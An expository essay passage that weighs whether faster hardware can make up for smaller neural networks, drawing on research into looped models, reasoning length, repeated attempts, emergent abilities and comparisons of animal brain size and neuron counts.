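*H* = ln(*s*) ÷ ln(*p*)

A network that is 99 per cent reliable at each step completes a task of about 69 steps half the time. At 99.9 per cent, it can do the same with a task of about 693 steps. A test of single steps would show an improvement of less than one percentage point, even though the network can handle tasks ten times as long with the same success rate.

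*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that slowing progress on short tests can hide rapid progress on long tasks. But task length grows only in proportion to the reduction in errors, since the error rate also fell by a factor of ten, from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. The growth looks explosive only when compared with the success rate, which was already close to 100 per cent.

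The team tested the idea with a task that needed almost no knowledge or planning. Each model received a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. On every turn it got one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The Qwen3 models had 4 to 32 billion weights, and the Gemma3 models had 4 to 27 billion. All of them had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

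All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but the larger ones kept the total correct for many more turns. Sinha and colleagues saw no sign of diminishing returns, although they tested at most four sizes per model family and did not try to fit a scaling law. Combining answers from several parallel attempts did not reproduce the benefit of size.

Even the best of these models, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50 per cent within 15 turns. At a steady 99 per cent per step, it would have taken 69 turns to fall that far, so its reliability must have dropped. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the model made. Models with more than 200 billion weights performed well with a long record if it was correct, but still did worse when it contained mistakes.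 Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem.

Reasoning also made a large difference when models had to add many numbers in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion weights, and Kimi K2, with just over a trillion, could not reliably add more than six when they had to answer at once. DeepSeek's R1, a version of V3 trained to reason, managed over 100 at the same size. OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 2,176, and the next best model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 432.

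On this task, writing out more steps in sequence helped far more than adding weights, which is good evidence that speed can sometimes substitute for size. But the task is a favorable case for speed, because adding numbers from a list takes very little memory. A pocket calculator would do better than any of the models. Sinha and colleagues say that success on this task is necessary but not sufficient for success on long real-world tasks.

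The formula also leaves out repair. A network that is 99 per cent reliable, but detects and corrects nine out of ten of its mistakes, has an effective error rate of 0.1 per cent and can manage 693 steps instead of 69. A small, fast network has spare time for such checks, but they work only if it can detect its own errors.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

The size objection would be strongest if abilities had thresholds, so that a network just below the necessary size lacked the ability entirely. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues argued in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that something like this happens. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it, smaller ones lack it, and extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. Under their definition, as quoted in *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026), performance stays near chance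 up to some critical scale and then rises well above chance. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) lists multi-digit arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian among their examples. Other researchers have used "emergent" for any ability that a model was not explicitly trained to have, as *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out, but that meaning doesn't imply a jump.

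Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the choice of metric creates the jumps. Many tests give credit only for an answer that is exactly right. Take a sum with a ten-digit answer, and suppose that larger models get each digit right more often:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 0.1 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 11 per cent |
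| 90 per cent | 35 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 90 per cent |

The left-hand column could rise steadily with size while the right-hand column stayed near zero and then rose sharply. This is the same compounding that shortens long tasks. The reply means that the smaller network already had part of the skill, and that someone with a finer measure could have seen the improvement coming. The jump still matters, because a bank can't use a balance with only nine of its ten digits correct.

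Later work shows that the reply explains only some of the jumps. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, cites several studies that found sharp changes in continuous measures too.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation that differs from both sides' original accounts. The researchers trained hundreds of small transformers on addition, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. The training sums had up to 35 digits, and the test sums had 40. At many sizes the networks split into two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly failed. The split remained when the researchers scored the networks with a continuous measure of error instead of counting exact answers.

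As the networks grew, the share that succeeded rose gradually. A researcher who trained only one network of each size, as is usual, could easily see a failure at one size and a success at the next, and report a sudden new ability. There was still a real minimum, since networks with a single layer never learned to do the longer sums, however wide they were, but it was well below the size at which most networks succeeded.

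The team found a similar pattern in real language models. They reset part of the last layers of two Qwen2.5 models and retrained each one 80 times on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up a tenth of the mixture, the model with 0.5 billion weights only sometimes relearned how to answer multiple-choice questions, while the model with 1.5 billion did so every time.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed such abilities through training, using saved copies of Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million weights, trained from ten seeds at each size. In one test, a model was given a sequence of numbers followed by most of a repeat, and had to supply the next number. The probability it gave to the right answer stayed very low for thousands of training steps, then jumped. The jump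 came at different times for different seeds, and some of the smallest models never made it. At 160 million weights and above, all ten models of each size learned the task, and larger models learned it sooner on average.

The jump coincided with a change in the attention heads. The researchers copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from a model that had just acquired the ability into the last copy saved before the jump. This gave the earlier copy most of the ability, so what it had lacked was mainly the right attention patterns.

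These results weaken the threshold version of the size objection. If one network learns a task and another of the same size doesn't, the second was not too small to learn it. Smaller networks may need luck or more training to learn what larger ones learn routinely. But the experiments used small networks and simple skills, so they don't rule out high thresholds for harder abilities. Running a trained network faster also doesn't give it a skill it failed to learn in training, unless it can reach the same result by writing out extra steps.

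### Adding processors

People sometimes confuse the nonlinearity in the size objection with the one behind Amdahl's doubts about parallel computers, which relates the number of processors to speed rather than the number of weights to ability. If a thousandth of a job cannot be split among processors, a thousand processors finish it about 500 times as fast as one, and a million processors only about 999 times as fast. Amdahl's nonlinearity therefore bears on premise 3 of the argument from faster components, which is about raw capacity, and not on premise 4.

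The computer scientist János Végh concluded from such curves that artificial networks could never become very large. His argument in *Which scaling rule applies to large Artificial Neural Networks* (Végh, 2020) starts from the messages between layers. If each of *m* units in one layer sends its result to each of *m* units in the next, there are *m*² messages, and they have to queue if they all share one channel. Végh counted only *m* computations for those *m*² messages. By his count, wider layers would spend a larger share of their time communicating, and past some point adding processors would make the machine slower.

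As evidence, he cited a 2016 finding that linking more than a few dozen computers did not make a network train any faster. He also cited a brain simulation that, by his account, stalled at 80,000 neurons on a machine designed for a billion. He concluded that existing designs limited networks to a size "just above the 'toy' level", and expected engineers to admit soon that large-scale AI was impossible on the old principles.

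That forecast has turned out to be wrong. By 2025, DeepSeek-V3 had 670 billion weights and Kimi K2 had about a trillion, and Kimi K3 has about 3 trillion. All three run on conventional digital chips.

The error is mainly in how Végh counts arithmetic and communication. A unit that receives *m* numbers has to do *m* multiplications, so a layer of *m* units does *m*² multiplications, not *m*. Each unit sends the same number to every unit that uses it, so the layer has only *m* different results to send. Wider layers therefore do more arithmetic for every number they pass on, the opposite of what Végh assumed. Large AI machines also have many separate links, not one shared channel, and their builders usually add processors to run a bigger network or serve more people, not to finish a fixed job sooner. The simulation is also weak evidence, because the 2018 study behind it, by van Albada and colleagues,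 modeled one small patch of cortex, and the figure of about 80,000 neurons was the size of that model.

Végh was right that speed does not grow in proportion to the number of processors. Each token passes through the 59 wafers that hold Kimi K3 one after another, so no single user gets an answer 59 times as fast as one wafer would give.

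## Experiments that trade network size for extra computation

A looped model passes its data through the same layers several times before it produces a token, so it is the closest experimental version of the equal-throughput comparison. Suppose the small reference network, with 50 billion weights, runs at 200 steps per second and uses ten steps for each token. It then produces 20 tokens per second, the same as the network with 500 billion weights, and does the same number of multiplications per token. If the two had the same training, any difference in quality should come from the number of distinct weights.

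A small network can also spend its extra steps on writing out its reasoning, or on making several attempts at a problem.

None of these experiments matches the comparison exactly. Researchers train a looped model to loop, which adds computation during training as well as use, whereas a faster chip only changes how quickly a finished network runs. A looped transformer may also need more memory than an ordinary one with the same number of weights, because each loop stores its own details of the earlier tokens. Written reasoning lets the network record intermediate results as well as take extra steps. Most experiments on reasoning compare short and long answers from one model, which shows what the extra steps add but not whether a small model can match a large one.

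### What one loop is worth

*How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) measured what a network gains by reusing layers instead of having more of them. The researchers trained 116 language models on educational web pages, using six budgets of training computation, the largest about 46 times the smallest. Every model ran each token through 20 layers. In the ordinary models, all 20 were different. The looped models had two layers at the start and two at the end that each ran once, and between them a block of 8, 4 or 2 layers that ran 2, 4 or 8 times respectively.

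At the same width, the looped models had about 61, 41 and 31 per cent of the ordinary model's weights but did nearly the same arithmetic per token. The team then fitted a scaling law of the usual form, except that an effective size took the place of the number of weights:

effective size = N_once + r^φ × N_rec

- N_once is the number of weights in the layers that run once.
- N_rec is the number of weights in the looped block.
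- r is the number of loops.
- φ is an exponent that measures how much the loops are worth.

If φ were 1, running a block four times would be as good as having four different blocks, and if it were 0, the repeats would add nothing. The best fit was 0.46, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.41 to 0.53. At that value, a block that runs four times counts as 1.9 blocks, and one that runs eight times counts as 2.6.

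Take an ordinary model with a billion weights, or 50 million in each of its 20 layers. The version with four loops compares with it as follows:

- distinct layers: 4 that run once + 4 in the loop = 8, or 400 million weights (410 million with a small extra layer that feeds the input back in before each loop)
- effective layers: 4 + 4^0.46 × 4 = 11.6, or 580 million weights

The looped model with 410 million weights predicts text about as well as an ordinary model with 580 million, but takes as much computation to train as the ordinary model with a billion.

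At the largest budget, the ordinary model reached a loss of 2.31, and the models with two, four and eight loops reached 2.34, 2.36 and 2.40. The gap did not close with scale: when the team trained one more pair, an ordinary model and one with four loops, using about 20 times as much computation as the largest budget in the main set, the looped model's loss was 0.06 higher, within the range for four loops in the smaller runs. Models with 18 and 24 layers gave almost the same exponent, 0.47.

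The exponent depends on the design. It rose to 0.65 when the researchers used hyperconnections, which carry data from one loop to the next in two parallel streams and let the network learn how to mix them. With this change, the model with two loops matched or beat the ordinary one at some budgets. Some of that gain may not come from looping, since the ordinary model did not get hyperconnections and might have improved with them too. The exponent fell to 0.38 when the researchers used a common shortcut that saves computation by adjusting the weights according to the last few loops only. The shortcut still lowered the loss, because the researchers used the saved computation to train on more text.

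### The tenfold case

The formula gives a rough answer to the size objection. Suppose every layer is in the loop, so that N_once is zero, and a network with a tenth of the weights runs ten loops:

- 10^0.46 × N ÷ 10 = 2.9 × N ÷ 10 = 0.29 × N

Looping makes the reference network, with 50 billion weights, equivalent to one with about 144 billion, or about 29 per cent of the full network's 500 billion. With the exponent for hyperconnections, 0.65, the share rises to 45 per cent.

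This is an extrapolation. Schwethelm and colleagues tested at most eight loops, and their models always had some layers outside the loop. They also expect the formula to hold only until the gains from looping level off. Taken literally, the formula implies that the small network would need about 150 loops to equal the full one, or about 35 with hyperconnections, but the data don't support applying it that far.

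Under the 2022 scaling law with its original constants, cutting a network from 70 billion weights to 7 billion raises its loss by 0.10. If looping brings the small network's effective size up to 29 per cent of the full size, the loss rises by only about 0.04, so speed makes up for a little more than half of the increase.

The same calculation can compare a network ten times faster with one ten times larger. Using the extra speed to loop the 70-billion-weight network ten times would lower its loss by about 0.025, while enlarging it to 700 billion weights would lower it by 0.045. The larger network is therefore the better choice, at least for predicting text. Both calculations combine fits from different experiments and assume the same training text, so the exact figures are not very reliable.

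### A looped model against ordinary ones

The models in that study were small by commercial standards and saw little text. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained a looped family called Ouro on 7.7 trillion tokens. The smaller Ouro has 1.4 billion weights in 24 layers and runs all of them four times per token. The researchers compared it with ordinary models of about three times its size, including Qwen3 and Gemma3:

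| | Ouro 1.4B, four loops | Qwen3 4B | Gemma3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights used per token, counting repeats | about 5.6 billion | 4 billion | 4 billion |
| Training text | 7.7 trillion tokens | 36 trillion | 4 trillion |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 82.4 | 59.6 | 68.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 78.9 | 72.9 | 68.7 |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 67.4 | 73.2 | 58.4 |

Ouro is well ahead of Qwen3 in mathematics but behind it on MMLU, which tests a lot of factual knowledge. The same is true when the larger Ouro, with 2.6 billion weights, is compared with the 8-billion-weight Qwen3. Ouro scored 90.9 on MATH500 against Qwen3's 62.3, and 74.6 on MMLU against Qwen3's 76.6.

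This table is poor evidence that loops improve reasoning and weights store knowledge, because the models differ in their training as well as their design. Qwen3 was trained on nearly five times as much text as Ouro. Ouro's last stage of training included 90 billion tokens of questions and answers, many with the reasoning worked out, which could explain part of its lead in mathematics. Qwen3 and Gemma3 are the same size and neither loops, yet they are 15 points apart on MMLU, so training can evidently make a bigger difference than the gap between Ouro and either of them. Ouro also does about 40 per cent more arithmetic per token, so the comparison isn't quite at equal throughput.

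### Facts and procedures

Better evidence comes from experiments that trained looped and ordinary networks on the same data. Zhu and colleagues tested storage with invented biographies, each giving a person's name, gender, date of birth, university, subject and employer. They trained networks of 1 million to 40 million weights on sets covering 20,000 to 500,000 people, repeating each biography 1,000 times. They then used the probabilities each network gave to the correct details to calculate how many bits of information it had memorised.

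Networks stored about 2 bits per weight whether they ran once or looped four times. One person's details, excluding the name, take up about 48 bits, so a network with 10 million weights can store the details of about 420,000 people. If the same ratio holds for much larger networks, the reference network with 500 billion weights can store 125 gigabytes of facts and the one with 50 billion can store 12.5 gigabytes. Extra speed makes up for the smaller capacity only if the network can look up facts it has not stored.

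Schwethelm and colleagues got a result that seems to conflict with this one when they fitted their formula to scores on factual questions instead of general text. The exponent was 0.58, although it should have been near zero if loops add no knowledge. The likely explanation is that the network has to understand the question and find the fact as well as store it, and extra loops may help with understanding and finding. Even so, the ordinary model scored best on these questions at every budget. The exponent was higher, at 0.71, for questions about a passage given to the model, where it needs to remember less. The results for mathematics and simple reasoning were too noisy to fit.

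Looping does far better on tasks that need few facts but many steps. In *CHASE*, Yu, Matsuo and colleagues (2026) gave networks nested sums such as (a × b) + c, with up to 24 operations, in arithmetic that wraps round at 23. The network had to answer without writing any working. In a second task, it saw 256 letters from an alphabet of four. Starting from the last letter, it had to find that letter's previous occurrence and move to the letter after it, 32 times in all. The researchers also trained networks on 100 billion tokens of ordinary text.

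| Task | A few layers, run once | The same layers, looped | As many different layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested sums | 4 layers: 7.5 per cent right | 4 layers, 6 loops: 99.4 per cent | 24 layers: 37.5 per cent |
| Following letters | 1 layer: 41.1 per cent right | 1 layer, 12 loops: 99.9 per cent | 12 layers: 99.9 per cent |
| Ordinary text | 6 layers: perplexity 21.5 | 6 layers, 4 loops: 19.8 | 24 layers: 16.4 |

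The networks in the first two rows are Mamba networks, which keep a running summary of the text so far. Those in the last row are transformers. Perplexity is another way to express loss. A perplexity of 20 means the network is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

In the letter task, a network with a twelfth of the layers matched the full one by running them twelve times, so extra computation fully made up for the smaller size. In the sums, the looped network did much better than the full one. Zhu and colleagues got a similar result with transformers. Three layers looped four times scored 92.2 per cent on the hardest sums, while twelve different layers scored 34.8 per cent. They suspect that looping helps because the task repeats one procedure. A looped network has to learn that procedure only once, while an ordinary network has to learn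 it separately in many layers.

On ordinary text, however, looping a 6-layer network four times closed only about a third of the gap with a 24-layer network. A network with 12 different layers, run once, did better than the looped network, reaching a perplexity of 18.5 with half the arithmetic.

Extra steps therefore make a network better at applying a few rules repeatedly, as in long calculations or following a chain of references. They also make it easier to combine facts. In another of Zhu's experiments, looped networks needed fewer examples to learn to answer questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of A?" Storing the facts requires weights, and so does much of ordinary text prediction, which draws on many facts and habits of language at once.

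### More loops than in training

A faster chip gives a trained looped model time to run more loops, but the extra loops may not improve its results. The smaller Ouro model, which was trained with four loops, scored 41 on MMLU with one loop, 60 with two, and 67 with three or four. Beyond four loops, its score fell slowly, to 64 at eight.

The decline was steeper in the Ouro models that were further trained to write out their reasoning. On a set of olympiad problems, the larger model's score fell from 76.4 per cent with four loops to 39.3 per cent with eight. The smaller model's score rose slightly with a fifth loop, from 71.6 to 72.3 per cent, and then fell too.

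Training with more loops might help, but Zhu and colleagues began with eight and cut the number to four because the loss kept jumping. Other teams have varied the number of loops during training so that the model can use more of them later. Schwethelm and colleagues review one such attempt, in which the gains levelled off at about the average number of loops used in training. Turning a tenfold increase in speed into ten times as many loops probably requires training a new model, which may not train well.

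Skipping loops is easier than adding them. Ouro has a small gate that can stop looping early for tokens that seem easy. With an average of 2.5 loops instead of 4, the smaller model still scored about 66 per cent on MMLU. Yu and colleagues adapted the idea to Mamba and skipped about half of the loops, which raised perplexity by only 3 to 4 per cent. These results suggest that most tokens gain little from the later loops.

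### Longer reasoning

Written reasoning is a more flexible use of speed, since a model that has learned to reason in text can write hundreds of tokens or thousands. In 2024 Snell and colleagues compared this kind of computation with making models bigger. According to *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025), Snell's team found that matching the amount of reasoning to the difficulty of the question worked better than only enlarging the model.

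Network size still matters when models reason at length. Zhu's team tested three sizes of Qwen3 on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The model with 1.7 billion weights solved 32.0 per cent of the problems, the one with 4 billion solved 61.3 per cent, and the one with 8 billion solved 73.0 per cent.

Looping and written reasoning may provide some of the same benefit. Before its extra training in reasoning, the smaller Ouro was 23 points ahead of the 4-billion-weight Qwen3 on MATH500. After that training, the two were close, with Ouro leading by 65.0 to 61.3 on the 2024 competition and trailing by 46.3 to 51.3 on the 2025 one. The competitions are different tests from MATH500, so the comparison is only suggestive.

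Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, looked at how the benefit changes as reasoning gets longer. They controlled the length directly. If a model tried to finish early, they added the word "Wait" so that it would continue, and when it reached the limit they made it answer. A version of DeepSeek-R1 with 32 billion weights took both years' competitions, 60 problems in all:

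| Tokens of reasoning | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2 per cent |
| 2,000 | 37.8 per cent |
| 4,000 | 46.5 per cent |
| 8,000 | 53.8 per cent |
| 12,000 | 55.8 per cent |
| 16,000 | 54.9 per cent |

A chip ten times as fast would let this model write 5,000 tokens in the time it used to take to write 500, and its score would rise from 28 to nearly 50 per cent. Another tenfold increase in speed would add only a few points. On a separate set of problems graded by difficulty, the model did best with about 1,000 tokens on the easiest and about 7,500 on the hardest.

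Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline after 12,000 tokens to overthinking, meaning that the model reasons past a correct answer to a wrong one. Their evidence is weak. The fall of 0.9 percentage points is about half of one problem out of 60. They also count 79 correct answers lost and only 24 gained after 12,000 tokens, a net loss of 55, which is more than the roughly 33 problems the model had right at that point. Their finding that the gains from extra tokens shrink is more believable than their finding that extra tokens do harm. The study covers only two models, both now old.

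Agarwal and colleagues tested eight models with 7 billion to 235 billion weights, comparing each model's shorter and longer answers to the same problems. On easy problems, every model's shorter answers were right more often. On hard problems, the models differed. Qwen3-32B got 22 per cent right with short reasoning and 45 per cent with long, while the original DeepSeek-R1 got 61 per cent right with short reasoning and 48 per cent with long. The researchers attribute the difference to how developers had trained the models to reason.

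This suggests that extra speed helps a model more if its training taught it to use long reasoning well. It doesn't prove that long reasoning harms DeepSeek-R1, because the models determined their own reasoning lengths, and a model on the wrong track will often write more before it stops.

### Repeated attempts

Faster hardware can also give a model time for more attempts at a problem. Zhu's team recorded how often each model solved a competition problem at least once in ten attempts. Comparing those figures with the next larger model's score on a single attempt gives a rough test of whether repeated attempts let a small model match a larger one. The DeepSeek models here are small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers.

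| Smaller model, ten attempts | Larger model, one attempt | 2024 problems | 2025 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | 55.6 against 61.3 | 33.3 against 51.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | 75.0 against 73.0 | 63.3 against 66.7 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B | DeepSeek 7B | 66.7 against 57.3 | 43.3 against 36.0 |

The smaller model did better in three of the six comparisons, but the comparisons favored it. Ten attempts by the smaller model take two to five times as much computation as one by the larger, if all the attempts are about equally long. The figures also assume that somebody can always recognise a correct answer among the ten.

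Real judges make mistakes, and even a good one can lose much of the benefit of extra attempts. The earlier example of ten attempts, each with a 10 per cent chance of being right, assumed a perfect judge and gave a 65 per cent chance of success. Suppose instead that the judge accepts 90 per cent of right answers and 10 per cent of wrong ones, then picks at random among those it accepts. Wrong answers are nine times as common as right ones, so half of the accepted answers are wrong. Ten attempts then succeed about 43 per cent of the time, and no number of attempts can raise the success rate above 50 per cent.

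Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, analyzed a simple mathematical model of this situation, in which a program makes several attempts to predict a number and a judge scores them. When the judge is perfect and there are already many attempts, increasing the number of attempts tenfold reduces the average squared error by a factor of 100. When the judge's standard is far enough from the truth, increasing the number of attempts beyond a certain point makes the result worse, because the judge is more likely to find an answer that fits its mistaken standard. The researchers also had small language models answer school mathematics questions, with other models as judges, and again found a best number of attempts.

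Their model also predicts that repeated attempts lose some of their advantage over further training as tasks get harder. Speed is therefore likely to help small models least on the problems where they are furthest behind.

The search method also matters. Agarwal and colleagues tried beam search, which keeps several partial answers and extends the ones to which the model assigns the highest probability. Keeping more partial answers took more computation but either lowered accuracy or left it unchanged. But with the best method for each type of model, accuracy kept rising with the amount of computation.

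### Tasks that do not wait

In all of these tests, the question stays the same while the model works. A robot, however, may have to catch a moving object, and extra steps delay its response. In *The Speedup Paradox*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied programs that control robots by refining a planned movement over several steps. More steps generally produce a better movement.

In one simulated catching task, a controller succeeded 95.3 per cent of the time with one step of computation and 98.4 per cent with three, when the simulation treated computation as instantaneous. The researchers then added the delays they had measured on a small 15-watt computer. With one step, the controller still succeeded 95.3 per cent of the time, but with three steps it succeeded 58.6 per cent of the time and with five, 50.0 per cent, because the longer delays meant it was acting on an outdated view.

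When things are moving, a controller that uses less computation can therefore outperform one that chooses better movements. When nothing moves, cutting the computation can instead make the robot slower to finish. Wang and colleagues reduced the computation in several controllers, for example by storing their weights less precisely. Each decision took less time, but the movements got worse, and when the computation was cut far enough, the robot needed so many more movements that the whole job took longer.

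## What brains of different sizes and speeds show

Brains provide a second way to test whether more parts or faster parts bring more ability. Neurons work in much the same way across animals, but an elephant's brain is about five million times as large as a honeybee's, and signals take more than 100 times as long to cross it. Nearly all the evidence comes from comparing animals that also differ in many other ways, because researchers can't build brains with a chosen size and speed.

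### Mass, neurons and cortical neurons

Brain mass is a poor guide to mental ability. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* points out that cows are no cleverer than mice, although their brains are more than 100 times as large. A large body has more skin to monitor and more muscle to control, which may take up much of the extra brain. Biologists therefore use the encephalization quotient, which is an animal's brain mass divided by the mass expected for its body size. Humans have the highest quotient, at about 7.5, followed by bottlenose dolphins at 5.3, while oxen have 0.5. But capuchin monkeys have a higher quotient than great apes, whose behaviour is more flexible, and the African elephant's 1.3 is about the same as a squirrel's.

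The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel proposed counting neurons instead. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) did this for an African elephant in *The elephant brain in numbers*. They cut half of its brain into 381 pieces, counted the cells and doubled the results. The whole brain weighed 4.6 kilograms, about three times as much as a human's.

| Neurons, in billions | Human | African elephant |
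|---|---|---|
| Cerebral cortex | 16.3 | 5.6 |
| Cerebellum | about 69 | 250.7 |
| Rest of the brain | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Whole brain | 86 | 257 |

The elephant has three times as many neurons as a human, but 97.5 per cent of them are in the cerebellum. Its cortex is more than twice as heavy as the human one but contains only a third as many neurons. Herculano-Houzel and her team concluded that human abilities are linked to the number of neurons in the cortex, not in the whole brain. They suspect that the elephant needs its huge cerebellum to control its trunk, which has no bones or joints to restrict its movement.

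The elephant is weaker support for this theory than it looks. Herculano-Houzel had earlier proposed that the best predictor of ability was the number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum combined. That measure would put the elephant far ahead of humans, so the theory fits the elephant only if the cerebellum is left out. Leaving it out is defensible, since the elephant has 45 neurons in the cerebellum for each one in the cortex, while other mammals average about four. But if the measure was chosen because of the elephant, the elephant's fit with it is not independent evidence.

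Other mammals mostly fit the pattern that more cortical neurons go with greater intelligence. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues estimate that gorillas and orangutans have about 9 billion cortical neurons, chimpanzees 8 billion, and macaques and baboons 1 to 3 billion. The elephant would rank between monkeys and great apes by neuron count, and it shares some abilities with apes, such as cooperating and recognising itself in a mirror.

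Whales are harder to rank. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* reports about a third as many cortical neurons as a gorilla has, and infers that large-brained whales and dolphins rank below the great apes. This ranking is a prediction from the theory and remains largely untested, because there is little solid evidence on how the two groups compare in behaviour. A 2014 study by Heidi Mortensen and colleagues, which used a different counting method, estimated that the pilot whale has 37 billion cortical neurons, which would mean that humans don't have the most.

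Differences among people also limit what the count can explain. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion cortical neurons, and individual counts ranged from 7.2 to 32 billion. If these figures are comparable with those for apes, some people have fewer cortical neurons than a typical gorilla.

The ranking could even reverse if researchers counted synapses, which are a closer counterpart than neurons to the weights of an artificial network. The elephant's cortical grey matter, the part that contains the neurons' cell bodies, has 3,661 neurons per milligram, and the human's has 21,450. Each elephant neuron therefore has about 5.9 times as much tissue to itself. Suppose that it also has 5.9 times as many synapses:

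- human cortex: 16.3 billion neurons × 1 = 16.3 billion units of synapses
- elephant cortex: 5.6 billion neurons × 5.9 = 33 billion units of synapses

On that assumption, the elephant's cortex has twice as many synapses as the human cortex. The assumption may well be wrong, and Herculano-Houzel's team left the number of synapses open. Until someone determines it, researchers can't use the elephant to test whether ability increases with the number of synapses.

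### Many neurons in a small head

A macaw's brain is the size of an unshelled walnut and a macaque's is the size of a lemon, yet the macaw has more neurons in its forebrain, according to Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to the term ‘bird brain’* (2016). The study it describes, *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (2016), reports neuron counts for more than two dozen bird species. On average, parrots and songbirds have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. Parrots and members of the crow family also have an unusually large share of their neurons in the pallium, the bird counterpart of the cortex.

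The count helped to explain how crows and parrots, with their tiny brains, can make tools, plan ahead and work out causes. Large numbers of neurons are a simpler explanation than wiring completely different from that of primates, which some scientists had supposed bird brains must have. A detailed study of pigeons found that their brains are organised similarly to those of primates. Herculano-Houzel, senior author of the neuron-counting study, acknowledged that nobody had firmly established the link between neuron count and intelligence.

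AI Impacts' *investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* compared two birds and two primates. One bird and one primate had similar numbers of neurons, and the other bird and primate had twice as many. The 83 participants read anonymous descriptions of how each animal behaves in the wild. On balance, they judged the pair with more neurons to be more intelligent, mainly because those animals used tools. They rated neither birds nor primates higher overall. With only four animals, the result depends heavily on which species the organisers picked.

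In larger samples the relationship is loose. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* reports that two groups of scientists who disagreed about the intelligence of dinosaurs and other extinct animals both concluded that neuron counts were too noisy to infer behaviour from. Comparisons are least reliable between distantly related species whose bodies and brains are organised very differently. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* also disputes the idea behind such comparisons, that the cortex or pallium is a general-purpose computer that varies between species mainly in capacity. Inferring a machine's ability from its raw capacity relies on much the same assumption about computer hardware.

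### A test for 36 species

In the best-known comparison of animals on a single kind of task, Evan MacLean and colleagues tested 36 species in 2014 for the ability to hold back an impulse. In one test, the animal sees food inside a transparent cylinder. It passes if it goes round to the open end, and fails if it reaches straight for the food and bumps into the wall. The review *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* reports that, among primates, species with larger brains did better.

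Smaller animals have since done surprisingly well. Isaksson, Urhan and Brodin (2018), in *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird*, gave the cylinder test to great tits, whose brains are 0.1 per cent the volume of a chimpanzee's. The birds passed 80 per cent of the time, almost as often as apes and crows. The three species in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* did as well as great apes. Even guppies, whose brains are less than a hundredth the size of the smallest in MacLean's study, performed like mammals and birds on such tasks (*Fish perform like mammals and birds in inhibitory motor control tasks*).

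These results may reflect the task more than the brains. Stopping a movement is among the easiest forms of self-control. Turning down a small reward now for a larger one later is much harder, and great apes, parrots and the crow family are notably good at it. A guppy's success at the easier task doesn't prove that small brains are enough for difficult thinking, but it does make MacLean's correlation weaker evidence that large brains are necessary. Other tasks are too hard to separate the species. All eight cleaner fish in one study failed a task in which they had to choose the smaller of two portions to receive the larger, but chimpanzees have failed it too.

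The best measure of brain size also varies between groups of animals. Among 39 species of carnivore, brain size relative to body size predicted success at solving problems. In birds, innovation and tool use follow relative but not absolute brain size, according to *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission*, because ostriches, emus and turkeys have large brains but poor cognitive skills. In primates, both the absolute and the relative size of the cortex work as measures. Yet *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* reports that body size predicted ability better than brain size did in one set of primate data. A heavier body probably doesn't itself make a monkey cleverer, so something else that goes with large size, such as diet or way of life, may account for part of the apparent effect of the brain.

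### Brain volume and test scores in people

Comparing people with one another avoids the differences between species. Researchers measure brain volume with a scanner and calculate its correlation with intelligence test scores. A correlation, written *r*, runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of the variation in one quantity that the other accounts for statistically.

| Study | People | *r* | Variance explained (*r*²) |
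|---|---|---|---|
| Pietschnig and colleagues, meta-analysis | over 26,000 | 0.24 | 5.8 per cent |
| Nave and colleagues, preregistered | 13,608 | 0.19 | 3.6 per cent |
| Cox and colleagues, preregistered | 18,426 | 0.276 | 7.6 per cent |

Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, combined 194 samples. They repeated the analysis in many reasonable ways because earlier reviews had reached different answers from much the same studies. The correlations between brain size and intelligence ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, or from 1 to 14 per cent of the variance, and three quarters were no higher than 0.26. Estimates have also fallen since the first brain-scan study, which found a correlation of 0.51 in 40 students in 1991.

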